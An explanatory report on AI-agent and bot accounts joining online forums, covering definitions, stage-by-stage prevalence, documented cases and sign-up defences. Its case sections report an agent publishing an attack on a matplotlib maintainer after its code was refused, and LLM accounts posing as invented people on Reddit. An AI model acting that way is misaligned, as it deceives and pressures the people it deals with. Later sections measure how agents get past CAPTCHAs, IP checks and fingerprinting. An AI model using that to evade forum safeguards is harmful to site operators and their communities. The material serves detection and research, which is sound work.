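# Bot and AI-agent accounts on public forums: how they are detected and what share of new sign-ups they form

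## What counts as a bot account, and the stages of joining a forum

An internet forum is a site where registered members post messages and reply to one another, often under pseudonyms. Joining usually takes a few minutes. A newcomer fills in a form, confirms an email address, perhaps solves a puzzle, and can then post. Software can complete the same steps. A bot account is one whose posts, votes or messages come mainly from software. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) dates the earliest bot account in its collection to December 2005, six months after Reddit, a network of thousands of discussion boards, opened.

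Many bots are welcome, such as Reddit's AutoModerator, which helps volunteer moderators enforce the rules of their boards and has posted more than 600 million comments since 2015. Others advertise, inflate votes or argue politics under invented names. Since 2025, AI agents have joined them. These are built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write fluent prose, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. An agent is an LLM connected to tools such as a browser or an email account, and it chooses its own steps towards a goal. It can find a forum, fill in the sign-up form, write plausible posts and answer the moderators. Forum operators would like to recognise these accounts and know what share of their new members they make up. That share depends heavily on which accounts operators count as bots, and when in an account's life they count them.

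### Where to draw the line

Researchers do not agree on what a bot is. In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) compared 18 definitions from academic work published between 2016 and 2024, and six more from companies and US government agencies. Some require that the program imitate a person, others only that the account run automatically. Several require bad intent, and a few include accounts that software controls only in part. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) describes how social scientists came to use "social bot" for almost any automation on social media, though often requiring that the program mimic a human.

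These choices change how many accounts count as bots. An account that posts the weather every morning under the name WeatherBot is a bot if automation is enough, but not if the program has to pass for a person. Ng and Carley's definition leaves out intent and imitation, and covers any automated account that creates, spreads or collects content, or makes and breaks connections between users. Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, requires software to run the account "predominantly or completely". Ferrara's test is more useful for forums now, because many people let an LLM write their sentences but still run their accounts themselves.

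An account can count as a bot whether or not the site allows it, and sites' rules differ. On Hacker News, a technology forum, the moderator dang has said that bots and generated comments were never allowed, apart from one official account that posts job threads. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reported that Reddit introduced an "[App]" label in March 2026 for accounts that automate in permitted ways.

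### Five kinds of account

The word "bot" is often used for five kinds of account that work quite differently. LessWrong, a discussion site devoted largely to AI and reasoning, is a good test case because its moderators have written separate rules for newcomers, people who use AI, and AI agents.

A scripted bot follows fixed instructions, such as pasting the same link under every new thread after it registers, or replying with a set phrase whenever someone uses a certain word. According to *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), such accounts were easy to spot because they had bare profiles, repeated messages and obvious patterns of activity. On LessWrong, an administrator reviews a new user's first contribution before it goes live, so a pasted advertisement would have to get past a human reader.

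An account that posts LLM-written text on a schedule is still a script. Every few hours, the program picks a thread, sends its text to an LLM with a standing instruction (such as to reply as a friendly engineer) and posts the output. The wording varies and fits the conversation, but everything else follows fixed rules, and a redesigned reply form may be enough to break the program. Fluent text like this can go unnoticed. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported on researchers who posted more than 1,700 LLM-written comments on a Reddit debating board and found that no member had questioned them. LessWrong forbids first-time writers to submit any AI-written text, and since March 2026 it has automatically rejected posts that score too high on its detector, including those by established users.

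Unlike a scheduled account, an AI agent can plan and respond to changes between posts. *ASTELD* (2026) classifies a system as an agent if it keeps a memory from one interaction to the next, makes multi-step plans towards a user's goal, uses outside tools to carry them out, and acts without a person approving each step. If an operator, the person or company running the software, tells an agent to get a paper discussed on LessWrong, the agent could read the rules, learn that newcomers face review, comment on someone else's post first, and reply to a moderator's questions. If the site's form changes, the agent can read the new one. LessWrong's rules allow an agent to type and submit the text, but it must work with a human who puts real thought into the content and vouches for it, and the main author must be an existing human account. The one exception is for an agent that holds little-known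 information and has good reason to believe that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

Agents vary in how autonomous they are, so it is not always clear which accounts count as bots. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) ranks autonomy by the user's role. Near the top of the scale the user is an "approver", whom the agent needs only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear, and at the top the user only observes. Most agents fall short of full autonomy. The approver level matters for forums because an operator might solve the sign-up puzzle personally, so that the check correctly detects a human, and then leave everything else to the agent.

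The AI-assisted user is a person who runs the account but has an LLM write some or all of the text. The EA Forum (2026), the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, allows a non-native speaker to have an LLM correct the grammar of a draft. It would ban for spam a user who feeds popular posts into an LLM and asks for thoughtful replies in order to build a reputation. The forum labels posts from "Partly" to "~Entirely" AI-written, using scores from Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. LessWrong counts a human draft that an LLM has substantially rewritten as LLM output, and requires its author to put it in a marked block. One contributor objected that he dictates his drafts, has Google's Gemini tidy them in his own style and then edits the result. The site's team was content with his posts, which scored 0.0 on the detector. He is not a bot, but under a strict reading of the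 rule he would have had to mark his posts.

The remaining case is a person who runs many accounts by hand. Some do it for money or for a government. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "troll farms", in which people are hired to manage fake personas for online propaganda. Others want anonymity. Guo and Caine's *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* found that content from the extra accounts Reddit users open to stay anonymous was more likely to break the rules. A rule about LLMs would not cover either group on LessWrong, because a human writes every word. One person with thirty accounts can distort a vote as much as thirty bots can, but those accounts don't count toward the bot share.

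The scripted bot, the scheduled LLM account and the AI agent are bot accounts, while the AI-assisted user and the person with many accounts are not. Real operations mix these types. According to *On Capturing the Narrative*, many influence campaigns now use AI to generate material in bulk and people to select, edit and post it. *Puppets or partners?* describes verified people who post, under their own names, text that an AI system has drafted for a coordinated campaign. Their posts would be included in a count of AI-written posts, even though their accounts would not count as bots.

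### Why repetition does not prove automation

People who complain about bots are often objecting to repetitive posts. Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot*, use "botting" to mean repetitive posting, whether manual, semi-automated or fully automated. They use an odd case to show why the distinction matters. In 2020 and 2021, accounts with similar rude names spread across Reddit, posting comments that contained only a mushroom emoji. It looked like a bot invasion, and users set up a board to fight it.

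Graham and Carlon collected 9,728 mushroom comments posted between January 2020 and March 2023 and identified 155 accounts using names, posting patterns, manual review and the ban lists of two bot-hunting groups. Of these accounts, 83.2% had posted ten mushrooms or fewer and only 8.4% more than twenty, although a spam program would have no reason to stop so soon. The researchers concluded that the invasion was largely people imitating one another for fun, and the board that supposedly opposed the mushrooms received more of them than any other. The case covers one joke on one site, so it can't be used to estimate how often repetitive accounts turn out to be human. It does show that identical comments from similarly named accounts, which most moderators would take for a script, can come from a crowd of people.

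High posting volume is also a misleading sign of a bot. *Don't Blame It on the Bots*, by the social network analysis company Graphika, gives the example of K-pop fans, who posted 100 million tweets around a single awards ceremony.

### What LLMs changed

Repetition used to be a fair sign of a bot, because varied text took people time to write. *Social Bots* (2017) argued that the cheapest arrangement at the time was to automate an account's behaviour while people still steered what it said. A relevant comment, or a good answer to "why do you want to join?", took somebody time, so it was some evidence of a person who cared. An LLM produces either in seconds at almost no cost. The best measurements come from job applications on Freelancer.com, which added a one-click AI writing tool in April 2023. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between how closely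 a letter fitted the job and whether the employer called back then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that well-fitted applications on the same site no longer predicted who would complete the job. Forums differ from job markets, but a moderator reading applications faces much the same problem, and a sincere newcomer who spends an hour on one probably gets less credit for it than before.

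### From sign-up attempt to surviving account

Joining a forum has several stages, and the share of bots differs at each. A sign-up attempt is a submitted registration, whether or not it succeeds. One program can submit hundreds, and many fail, for instance at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A new account is one created after a registration passes such checks, whether or not it ever posts. The third stage is the first post, which many members never write. The last stage is remaining on the forum after moderators remove the accounts they object to.

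For example, suppose a small forum receives 250 sign-up attempts in a month, 150 from bots and 100 from people. The checks stop 140 of the bots, and ten of the people give up. That leaves 100 new accounts, ten of them bots. Nine of the bots go on to post, but only 36 of the 90 people do, since most people join a forum to read. Moderators then remove seven bots and, by mistake, three people.

| Stage | All | Bots | Bot share |
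|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up attempts | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| New accounts | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Accounts that have posted | 45 | 9 | 20% |
| Accounts still standing | 90 | 3 | about 3% |

All four percentages are correct for the same forum in the same month. A company that guards sign-up forms would tend to publish a figure like the 60%, and a researcher who downloads old accounts would find a figure like the 3%.

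Sun and colleagues studied Reddit bots that had already reached the last stage, so their sample consists mostly of long-lived, helpful programs. They took their 3,389 bots from public lists on which users vote "good bot" or "bad bot", and kept only accounts with at least ten votes. They acknowledge that covert bots tend to disappear before collecting that many. They found that the number of active bots had been falling since early 2022, but this applies to bots that people recognise and rate, and is little guide to the number of agents that pass for members.

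Forums can also check accounts after sign-up. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* describes a plan in which Reddit asks for evidence of a human only from accounts that already look automated. Such a check can lower the share of bots among surviving accounts without changing their share among new accounts.

### How detectors go wrong

Nobody can read the bot column of that table directly off a real forum. Moderators have a detector, which may be a program or a person's judgement, and detectors err in both directions. Four terms describe the errors and what they lead to:

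- Prevalence is the true share of bot accounts in a stated group of accounts at a stated time.
- Sensitivity is the share of real bot accounts that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of human accounts that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots.

If a detector flags eight of the ten bots and nine of the 90 people among the same 100 new accounts, prevalence is 10%, sensitivity is 80% and the false positive rate is 10%. Eight of the 17 flagged accounts are bots, so precision is 47%, and more than half of the flagged accounts belong to people. A forum that announced "17% of our new accounts are bots" would overstate the true share of 10%.

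On the 250 sign-up attempts, the same detector, with the same two error rates, flags 120 of the 150 bots and ten of the 100 people. Its precision rises to 92% only because bots make up a larger share of the accounts. The flagged share is 52%, now below the true 60%. Calculating prevalence from a flagged share requires both error rates, and the corrected figure can be higher or lower than the flagged share.

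Measuring those rates requires accounts already known to be human or bot, and people are poor at telling which is which. Ng and Carley cite a study in which security students identified bots about as accurately as random guessing. The false positive rate also depends on whose accounts are tested. Graphika describes a check of one bot-scoring tool against known accounts, in which the tool marked 18% of Reuters journalists and roughly half the members of the US Congress as bots.

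## Documented cases of AI agents joining human forums

Bot accounts that pass for ordinary members rarely become public knowledge. Known cases have usually come to light because the accounts announced themselves or their operators slipped up or confessed. The cases below are therefore more useful for showing what software has managed to do on forums than for estimating how often it happens. For each case, it helps to know who ran the accounts, what the accounts did, whether they declared themselves, how people found them out, and how much the software did without a person, which is usually the hardest to establish.

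### iLands: agents looking for paid work

iLands is a company that hosts AI agents with names, profile pictures and lasting memories. Its users create the agents, and the company supplies the computing and the tools. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, has explained the economics on X. A new agent gets between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens, which here means an internal currency: 1,000 tokens pay for roughly a dollar's worth of computing. The average agent spends about 230 a day, so its starting budget lasts between two and six weeks. After that it needs income. An agent that runs out enters "Deep Rest", a state from which Tang says it can recover.

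In August and September 2026, many of these agents tried to earn money from strangers, mostly by email. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Ernie Smith described getting more than a dozen messages in three days. One agent, under the name Leo Ashford, corrected a myth that Smith had repeated on his website's error page, then offered its services as a researcher. The agents usually asked for around $25. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* for the news site 404 Media, quoted Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness. Sebo had received about 40 such emails in a week, most of them asking for money in some form. Dan Goodin also reported on the emails for Ars Technica. Sales seem to have been rare. On its homepage, the company celebrates an agent that earned $25 for a history of a railway tunnel.

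Some AI agents have used forums to find people to email. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* reproduces an email from "Christopher", an iLands agent that had come across Kgomo's publishing tool on Hacker News and offered to write a memo on how to position it. A week earlier, the founder of a database product had received emails from two agents, one of them from iLands, after posting on the same site. An agent that only reads a forum and emails its members does not appear among the forum's new accounts.

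Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reported that the subject lines of these emails mentioned an AI agent, so nobody needed a detector to recognise them. One agent, Yun, wrote that it ran on a budget "that drains with every action" and called looking for work "a survival mechanic". The word "survival" was an exaggeration, since an agent in Deep Rest can recover.

All the figures for the operation's size come from the company. In August, as Tangermann noted, iLands' official account boasted that more than 700 of its agents had their own X accounts. Tang put the total number of agents at more than 27,000 in a post that was circulating by 10 September. By 23 October, the company's homepage, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, listed 77,508 active agents. It also listed 5,210 agents, about 7% of the active total, that had posted, interacted or updated a profile on X at least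 once. No outsider has checked these numbers. Even if they are right, they don't show what share of X's new accounts are agents, because calculating that also requires the number of people who joined X in the same period. They also don't cover forums.

### Agents at the door of Mastodon servers

Mastodon is a social network of thousands of independent servers, each with its own rules and usually run by a volunteer. Several of these volunteers complained about agents trying to register in the same weeks as the iLands emails. The evidence that iLands was responsible is much weaker in this case.

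The best-documented cases come from toot.wales, a Welsh server. On 7 September its administrator, jaz (2026), described an agent that had tried to create an account and then appealed against its suspension. The agent listed the activities the server's policy prohibited, such as mirroring content and automated hashtag posting, and argued that it had done none of them. It also emailed the help line. By 16 September the server had a new policy that charged AI agents $100 for an account and $10 for every email they send. That day jaz published an email from an agent that signed itself Arkady Karaitiana. According to the email, the agent had registered that afternoon before reading the policy. It could not meet the terms, which included naming a human owner, so it would not post and wanted the account deleted, but jaz maintained that it still owed $110.

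Arkady's case is about as clear a public example as there is of a declared agent getting through a forum's sign-up. The account would count among the server's new accounts for September, but not among accounts that had posted or, after its deletion, among surviving accounts. In the two posts, jaz does not identify the platform behind the agents.

One administrator did name iLands, but second-hand and with open uncertainty. On 14 September, the administrator of wandering.shop, who posts as Managing Barista and Janitor (2026), blamed spam in Mastodon registrations on agents "from iLands or whatever the latest thing" was, and went back to handing out invite codes. About an hour earlier, the administrator had explained that other servers were affected but wandering.shop was not, and had linked to Smith's article, which is about emails.

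Michael Szell (2026), of the data science server datasci.social, reported on 30 August that attempted sign-ups had risen by more than 1,000% in a few weeks. He blamed AI bots and added a rule that only humans may join, while remarking that the bots wouldn't care. He gave no base for the percentage, which could mean a rise from two attempts a week to 23, or from 200 to 2,300. The figure also counts attempts, many of which may have failed. Szell did not explain how he knew that AI was behind them.

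A sudden rise could have had another cause. *"Boom Protocol" Spam* (2026), from IFTAS, an organisation that supports volunteer moderators on networks like Mastodon, collected advice on a separate campaign of bulk registrations in early September. One administrator rejected dozens of these accounts by hand, then set up a filter that blocked 59 more attempts in about eight hours. IFTAS warned that the campaign had changed its approach several times within days and had quickly overcome each countermeasure. An AI agent adapting to obstacles could produce this pattern, but so could a person who watches the results and edits a script. IFTAS suspected that somebody was doing roughly the latter, and asked administrators not to share details in public.

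An account named favour_ilands published *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish articles. The article, which was online by mid-October, gives a four-step method for checking news claims and applies it to the coverage of agents' emails. Judging by the username, the author is probably an iLands agent commenting on reports about agents like itself, but anyone can pick a username.

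In an apology to Sebo quoted by Koebler, Tang said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". iLands then added an unsubscribe link. The company presumably has the records to back up Tang's claim, but it also has an interest in the claim because it sells the idea of independent agents. Kgomo pointed out that, according to iLands' documentation, an agent's enabled capabilities and permissions determine whether it can contact strangers. The text of an email cannot show which instructions the agent followed or whether a person looked at the message first.

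### Plausible applications to a small Mastodon server

The iLands agents were open about being software. A year earlier, Kyle Kingsbury, who helps run a Mastodon server called woof.group, had encountered a campaign whose accounts hid that they were software. The server has about 600 members, most of them queer people interested in leather and kink. Newcomers have to write a sentence or two about their connection to the scene, which keeps out people who arrive by accident. In almost six years, only a handful of spam accounts had got past this question.

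In July 2025 a user named mrfr applied to join the community. The application mentioned particular interests and consent, and used the community's vocabulary. Kingsbury thought it sounded slightly like an LLM, but so do some applications from real members, so he approved it. A few hours later the account advertised a report on graphene batteries and linked to Market Research Future, the company whose name the username abbreviates.

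Other servers also received mrfr accounts. Whoever or whatever wrote the applications had matched each persona to the server. One account posed as a car enthusiast. Another applied to loud.computer, a server with seven users, and claimed to love experimental art and strange corners of the internet. The moderators of ni.hil.ist turned down an applicant who claimed to be looking for existential reflection.

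Kingsbury suspects that the company, or a marketing firm working for it, ran an automated campaign in which an LLM assessed each server, wrote the application and posted the links. He called the company to ask and had not heard back when he published his account. His main argument for automation is that researching a tiny server and writing a tailored application takes a person time, and a person would have noticed that the server had active moderators and few readers. One of the posts also misdescribed the report it advertised. This makes it likely that an LLM wrote the text, but it does not show that an agent was involved. A script that passed each server's description to an LLM could have done the same, and so could a poorly paid worker with a chatbot.

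The mrfr accounts were easy to catch once they had posted. They shared a name, linked to the same website and connected from Indian internet addresses, so administrators who shared information soon saw the pattern. These signs would have been easy to avoid, and another account that advertised the same company's reports in July 2025 used the name citycaptures. The mrfr accounts also made no effort to behave like members before advertising.

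Kingsbury doubted that moderators could keep out better bots without turning away real people, and he expected bots to one day contest moderators' decisions by email. The agent on toot.wales did so fourteen months later.

### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich, who have stayed anonymous, ran a secret experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers' accounts posted about 1,700 comments, and members did not suspect them. Unlike the mrfr accounts, which gave themselves away because they had something to sell, these accounts were only trying to win arguments.

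From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted LLM-written comments to measure how persuasive they were. Some comments were written in the voice of invented people with relevant experience, including a trauma counsellor, a male victim of statutory rape and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another LLM first used the posting history of the person who had started the discussion to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the argument could be tailored to them. The researchers' draft paper reported that the LLM-written comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did.

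The researchers did not disclose on any of the accounts that AI wrote the comments, although the board's rules require it. They told the moderators in March 2025, after collecting their data, and the moderators told members in late April. The moderators' notice listed 13 accounts and mentioned others that Reddit had already removed, so Reddit's systems had caught some of the accounts, although members had not.

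The dispute that followed was mostly about consent. The moderators complained to the university that the researchers had experimented on people without asking them, used false identities on sensitive subjects, and started personalising arguments without returning to the ethics committee. The researchers replied that the study was impossible if people knew about it, and that society needed to know how persuasive LLMs could be in practice. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make legal demands.

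The researchers chose the board, designed the personas and, by their own account, read every comment before it was posted. Software wrote the comments under invented identities, so these were bot accounts in the sense used here, but they were not agentic. The case shows that LLM text can hold its own in a long argument with attentive readers, but not whether an agent could have run the accounts for four months without help.

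### Old accounts on PhysicsForums

The accounts described so far were all new, but a case on PhysicsForums, a science discussion site that Greg Bernhardt founded in 2001, suggests that moderators shouldn't assume old accounts are safe. An archived copy from 2019 shows that a member named ravenprp had written 74 posts, mostly as an engineering student asking for help. By 2025 the same profile had 2,891. In the additional posts, he claimed at different times to be a structural engineer, a biologist and a hiring manager at a chemical plant. In one dated 2007, he claimed to be a language model from OpenAI, which was founded in 2015.

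PhysicsForums numbers its posts in sequence, so a higher number should mean a later date. Outside investigators sampled 30,000 posts and looked for high numbers with old dates. These mismatches can have innocent causes, and the investigators excluded the largest such case, an archive of about 150,000 posts that the site had imported from another forum in 2022. They estimated that about 115,000 of the remaining posts, or 1.6% of all posts on the site, were LLM-written and backdated. Somebody had inserted them in waves between March 2023 and February 2024, under the names of at least 110 members, including Bernhardt himself. The method finds only posts with false dates, so the estimate excludes any LLM-written posts with accurate dates.

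Nothing marked these posts as machine-written. In November 2024 a member noticed that an account last logged in to in 2012 had posts dated 2022, but those in the discussion agreed that the database had a fault. When the investigators wrote to Bernhardt, he said the posts were an internal test of a bot that would answer questions left unanswered for a year or more. He said that the test had failed and that his documentation had not been the best. The investigators found it hard to reconcile this explanation with the use of so many real people's names over almost a year.

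The site itself added the posts, so no agent made any decisions and no detector at the sign-up form could have helped. A count of new accounts would have missed the episode because it involved no new accounts. The case is unusual because outsiders can't write to a forum's database. But they can buy or steal old accounts, and a rule that treats old accounts as trustworthy would apply to those too.

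### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python programming library for drawing graphs that gets about 130 million downloads a month. Its code is on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code that works partly as a forum, since anybody can register, propose a change and argue with the maintainers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh described what happened when an account named MJ Rathbun did this in February 2026.

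Matplotlib had recently received many poor contributions from people using AI coding tools, and it required that any new code come with a human who could show they understood it. Rathbun was an AI agent running on OpenClaw, a program for running agents on one's own computer, and its website stated this. Shambaugh closed its request to add code as routine. The agent then published a post attacking his character, which he read as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

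Unlike the agents in the other cases, Rathbun responded to a moderator's refusal by appealing to the public. The agent on toot.wales, for example, appealed through the server's own channels. The Shamblog called Rathbun's response a first-of-its-kind case of misaligned AI behaviour outside the laboratory. An AI is misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people responsible for it want.

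When Shambaugh first published, on 12 February, nobody knew who ran the agent, so the word "autonomously" in his summary was a reasonable inference from its behaviour. An anonymous person later came forward as the operator. This person had set up the agent as an experiment, and denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it appeared. The operator also shared the agent's personality file, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. If all this is true, the agent chose its target and method, but a person had made it combative. There is little outside evidence for the operator's account, which also reduces the operator's blame.

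### How much the software did alone

Other reports of autonomous agents have also been questioned. On 2 September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, which contains two emails from self-described autonomous agents about how websites try to keep bots out. The sender of the first claimed to be an instance of Claude with a rented server, $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that money into $10. A commenter called X asked how autonomous the senders really were, saying that people passing off their own odd behaviour as that of an autonomous LLM had become a familiar kind of news story and crypto scam. Schneier answered "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI.

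Style can show that an LLM wrote an email, but not who decided to send it, because anyone can ask a chatbot to write as an independent agent and paste the result into an email. Schneier's reply does not settle X's question, and he did not claim that it did.

People also have reasons to overstate or understate how much the software did. Companies that sell agents and hobbyists who want attention look better if their agents seem to act on their own. An operator whose agent has insulted somebody has a reason to blame the agent. The Zurich researchers had the opposite incentive, because their defence was partly that a human had checked every comment. Asking who took each step is more useful than asking whether an account was autonomous.

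| Case | Who opened the account | Who wrote the posts | Who decided to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkady on toot.wales | The agent, by its own account | It never posted | It never posted |
| mrfr on Mastodon | Unknown | Probably an LLM | Unknown |
| Zurich experiment | The researchers | LLMs | The researchers |
| PhysicsForums | The members, years earlier | LLMs | The site's management |
| MJ Rathbun on GitHub | Unclear | An LLM | The agent, according to its operator |

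The column on who opened the account matters most for sign-ups, but it has the weakest evidence. Only Arkady's case includes direct testimony that an agent registered itself, and that testimony is the agent's own email. Many agents may well have registered themselves, but the forum would see the same account if the operator had signed up.

The best evidence would be a complete, timestamped record of the run, with every instruction the agent received, every model output and every use of a tool. For Arkady, it would show whether the owner told the agent to join Mastodon or only told it to find readers and left the rest to the model. The record would have to start with the setup, because a personality file like Rathbun's can shape everything that follows without mentioning the act in question. It would also have to come from someone other than the operator, who could edit it. The obvious candidate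 is the company that hosts the agent or supplies the model. The forum could then check the record against its own logs to see whether the registration arrived when the agent was filling in the form.

Without such a record, researchers could give the same model the same instructions and the same refusal many times, and count how often it did what the real agent had done. If Rathbun's model wrote an attack on the maintainer in ten runs out of a hundred, the operator's story would become quite believable. If it never did so in a thousand runs, human involvement would look more likely. The test has limits, because companies update and withdraw their models and an agent's accumulated memory is hard to reconstruct. A positive result would show only that the agent could have acted alone.

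Response times are easier to obtain than other evidence that an account is run by an AI agent, but they are weaker evidence. An account that answers within seconds at every hour for three days probably has no person approving each message. But a simple script can do the same, and an agent whose operator approves every message may post at the same hours as an ordinary human user.

No public evidence of the first kind exists for any of the agents described here. iLands is in the best position to supply some, by publishing the instructions and logs for the 40 or so emails to Sebo with the owners' names removed. Outsiders could then check its claim that a review found no human direction behind them.

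## Checks at the moment of sign-up

At sign-up, a forum can check which network the applicant is using, which browser opened the page, how the applicant handles a puzzle, whether the email address works, and what the applicant writes. Sites combine these checks in different ways, but applicants usually meet them in about that order, and an account that fails an early check never reaches the later ones. None of the checks shows the forum what instructions an operator gave an agent.

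One of the two emails that Schneier published in September 2026 is mostly a list of the checks that stopped its author, the agent with 24 hours to earn a few dollars. The agent, which signed itself Tenner, blamed CAPTCHAs, the reputation of its network address and rules about the age of accounts. "Identity verification blocked me zero times in twenty hours," it wrote, but it explained that it never got far enough to meet an identity check, and its operator had forbidden it to defeat one. The list is an unchecked self-report, so its examples need to be compared with measurements.

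### IP reputation

Every connection comes from an IP address, a number that shows which network it belongs to. Commercial services track which addresses belong to data centres and which have recently sent spam, and a site can look up a visitor's address before it shows a page. If the address belongs to a data centre, the site infers that the visitor is probably a program, because few people browse the web from a rented server.

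Refusing sign-ups from certain network addresses stops the cheapest bots. Tenner, which ran on a rented server, reported that GitHub and Hacker News had refused its address. In the next line, it said that Hacker News had let it register but hid its posts from everyone else (shadowbanning). The two statements are hard to reconcile. If the second is right, Tenner's account counts as a new Hacker News sign-up, although no other member can see its posts.

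Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, measured how much an address reveals about a visitor. They built ten decoy websites, nine of them protected by one or more common defences. Each page had a three-field form, much like a sign-up form, and a visit succeeded if the visitor submitted it with a code that the page had just generated. Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, the researchers sent twelve programs to these sites. Six were older tools that download pages or control a browser with a script. The other six were AI agents that can use the web: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Agent, BrowserUse, Skyvern and Crawl4AI. For comparison, the researchers also visited the sites themselves from two of their own computers. They analysed 1,383 visits. Cloudflare, which protects about a fifth of all websites, blocked another 61 before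 they reached the researchers' servers, so the results exclude these easily detected visits.

The biggest difference was where the agent ran. Some agents run on the owner's own computer and use its home or office connection. The reputation service that the researchers used rated none of those addresses as data centres, the same as for human visits. ChatGPT Agent runs in the cloud, and 88% of its addresses belonged to data centres. Skyvern and the ordinary cloud version of BrowserUse also run remotely, but only 1 or 2% of their addresses were rated as data centres, because they connect through home networks. A program that guessed the tool behind each visit from its address alone was right 59.6% of the time.

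Bot checks can also let obvious bots through if their IP addresses have a good reputation. Cloudflare's free bot protection let through simple download tools that identified themselves by name in their requests. The researchers concluded that it was blocking only known data centres, and that their university's addresses had too good a reputation to trigger it.

The people this check wrongly stops either share an address with somebody else's bot or seem to be in a data centre when they are not. They include users of virtual private networks, employees whose company routes its traffic through a remote server, and phone customers whose carrier puts many of them behind one address. They often have no way of knowing why the form refuses them.

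### Browser fingerprinting

A script on the sign-up page can record the browser's version, the screen size, the installed fonts, the number of processor cores and which permissions the browser grants. The server can also examine the message a browser sends to open an encrypted connection, which lists the encryption methods the browser supports. Together these details form a fingerprint. The site infers that the browser is automated if the fingerprint matches a known automation tool or contains contradictory details, such as two different version numbers for the same browser.

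Fayolle and colleagues left out fingerprints from simple download tools, trained a program on 80% of the rest, and tested whether it could identify the source of the other 20%. They repeated this with ten random splits.

| Signals used | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Opening message of the encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| IP address and network | 59.6% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93.1% |
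| All signals together | 99.3% |

Agents that run in the cloud were easier to recognise than those on the owner's computer, because their operators run many copies of one fixed set-up. ChatGPT Agent always reported the same screen size, which no other visitor had, and its opening message alone identified it every time. It also identifies itself openly by signing its requests. Agents on the owner's computer use the owner's browser, and their opening messages often matched those of human visits. Only details gathered inside the browser reliably distinguished them from people. The "stealth" modes that some tools advertise tended to make the tools easier to detect, because these modes change some details and leave others that no longer fit.

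The 99.3% comes from a test in which the program chose among specific tools it had already seen, and the "human" class was two Linux computers belonging to the research team, so it does not show that a forum could catch 99.3% of agents. Every machine the team controlled reported eight processor cores, so a count of 32 pointed to Skyvern, but on a real forum it might point to a person with an expensive desktop. The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to other browsers, operating systems or hardware. The false positive rate among ordinary applicants is therefore unknown, and where agents are rare, even a low rate would mean that many of the flagged accounts belong to people.

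People with old devices, unusual software or privacy settings that blur their fingerprint seem most likely to be mistaken for bots. A fingerprint also shows only what filled in the form, so an account registered by an agent would look like a bot even if a person wrote every post.

### CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA used to be a row of distorted letters. Many current versions also record how the visitor moves and clicks, and some show most visitors no puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores a visit from signals such as cursor movements, cookies and browsing behaviour. The site infers from a pass that a person was present at that moment. That inference can be wrong because CAPTCHA farms employ poorly paid workers to solve puzzles for bots.

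Fayolle and colleagues protected separate sites with reCAPTCHA v3, with Cloudflare's Turnstile, which mostly inspects the browser in the background, and with Prosopo, an open-source CAPTCHA that asks the visitor to complete a task. None of the six older tools got past Prosopo or Turnstile. The AI agents did better, though Prosopo stopped BrowserUse and Crawl4AI, and Skyvern ran out of time on it. ChatGPT Agent solved Prosopo's puzzle and failed only on sites running Turnstile. OpenClaw got through all nine protected sites, as did Claude for Chrome with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. With another Claude model, Claude for Chrome found the right spot on the Prosopo puzzle but failed to click it.

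Another of the nine sites used Anubis, which makes the visitor's computer do a small calculation before the page opens, so that mass visits take a lot of computing. It stopped only the three download tools, which cannot run the calculation. The calculation adds little work for an agent that opens one account on one forum.

Harder puzzles still make a difference, at least in the laboratory. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) built ten kinds of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser, including sliders, jigsaws, tile puzzles and icons that the visitor must click in the right order. They tested eight AI models on these puzzles, all of which could see the page and operate the mouse. The table gives the average share of puzzles that the five strongest models solved.

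| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder versions | Solving process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

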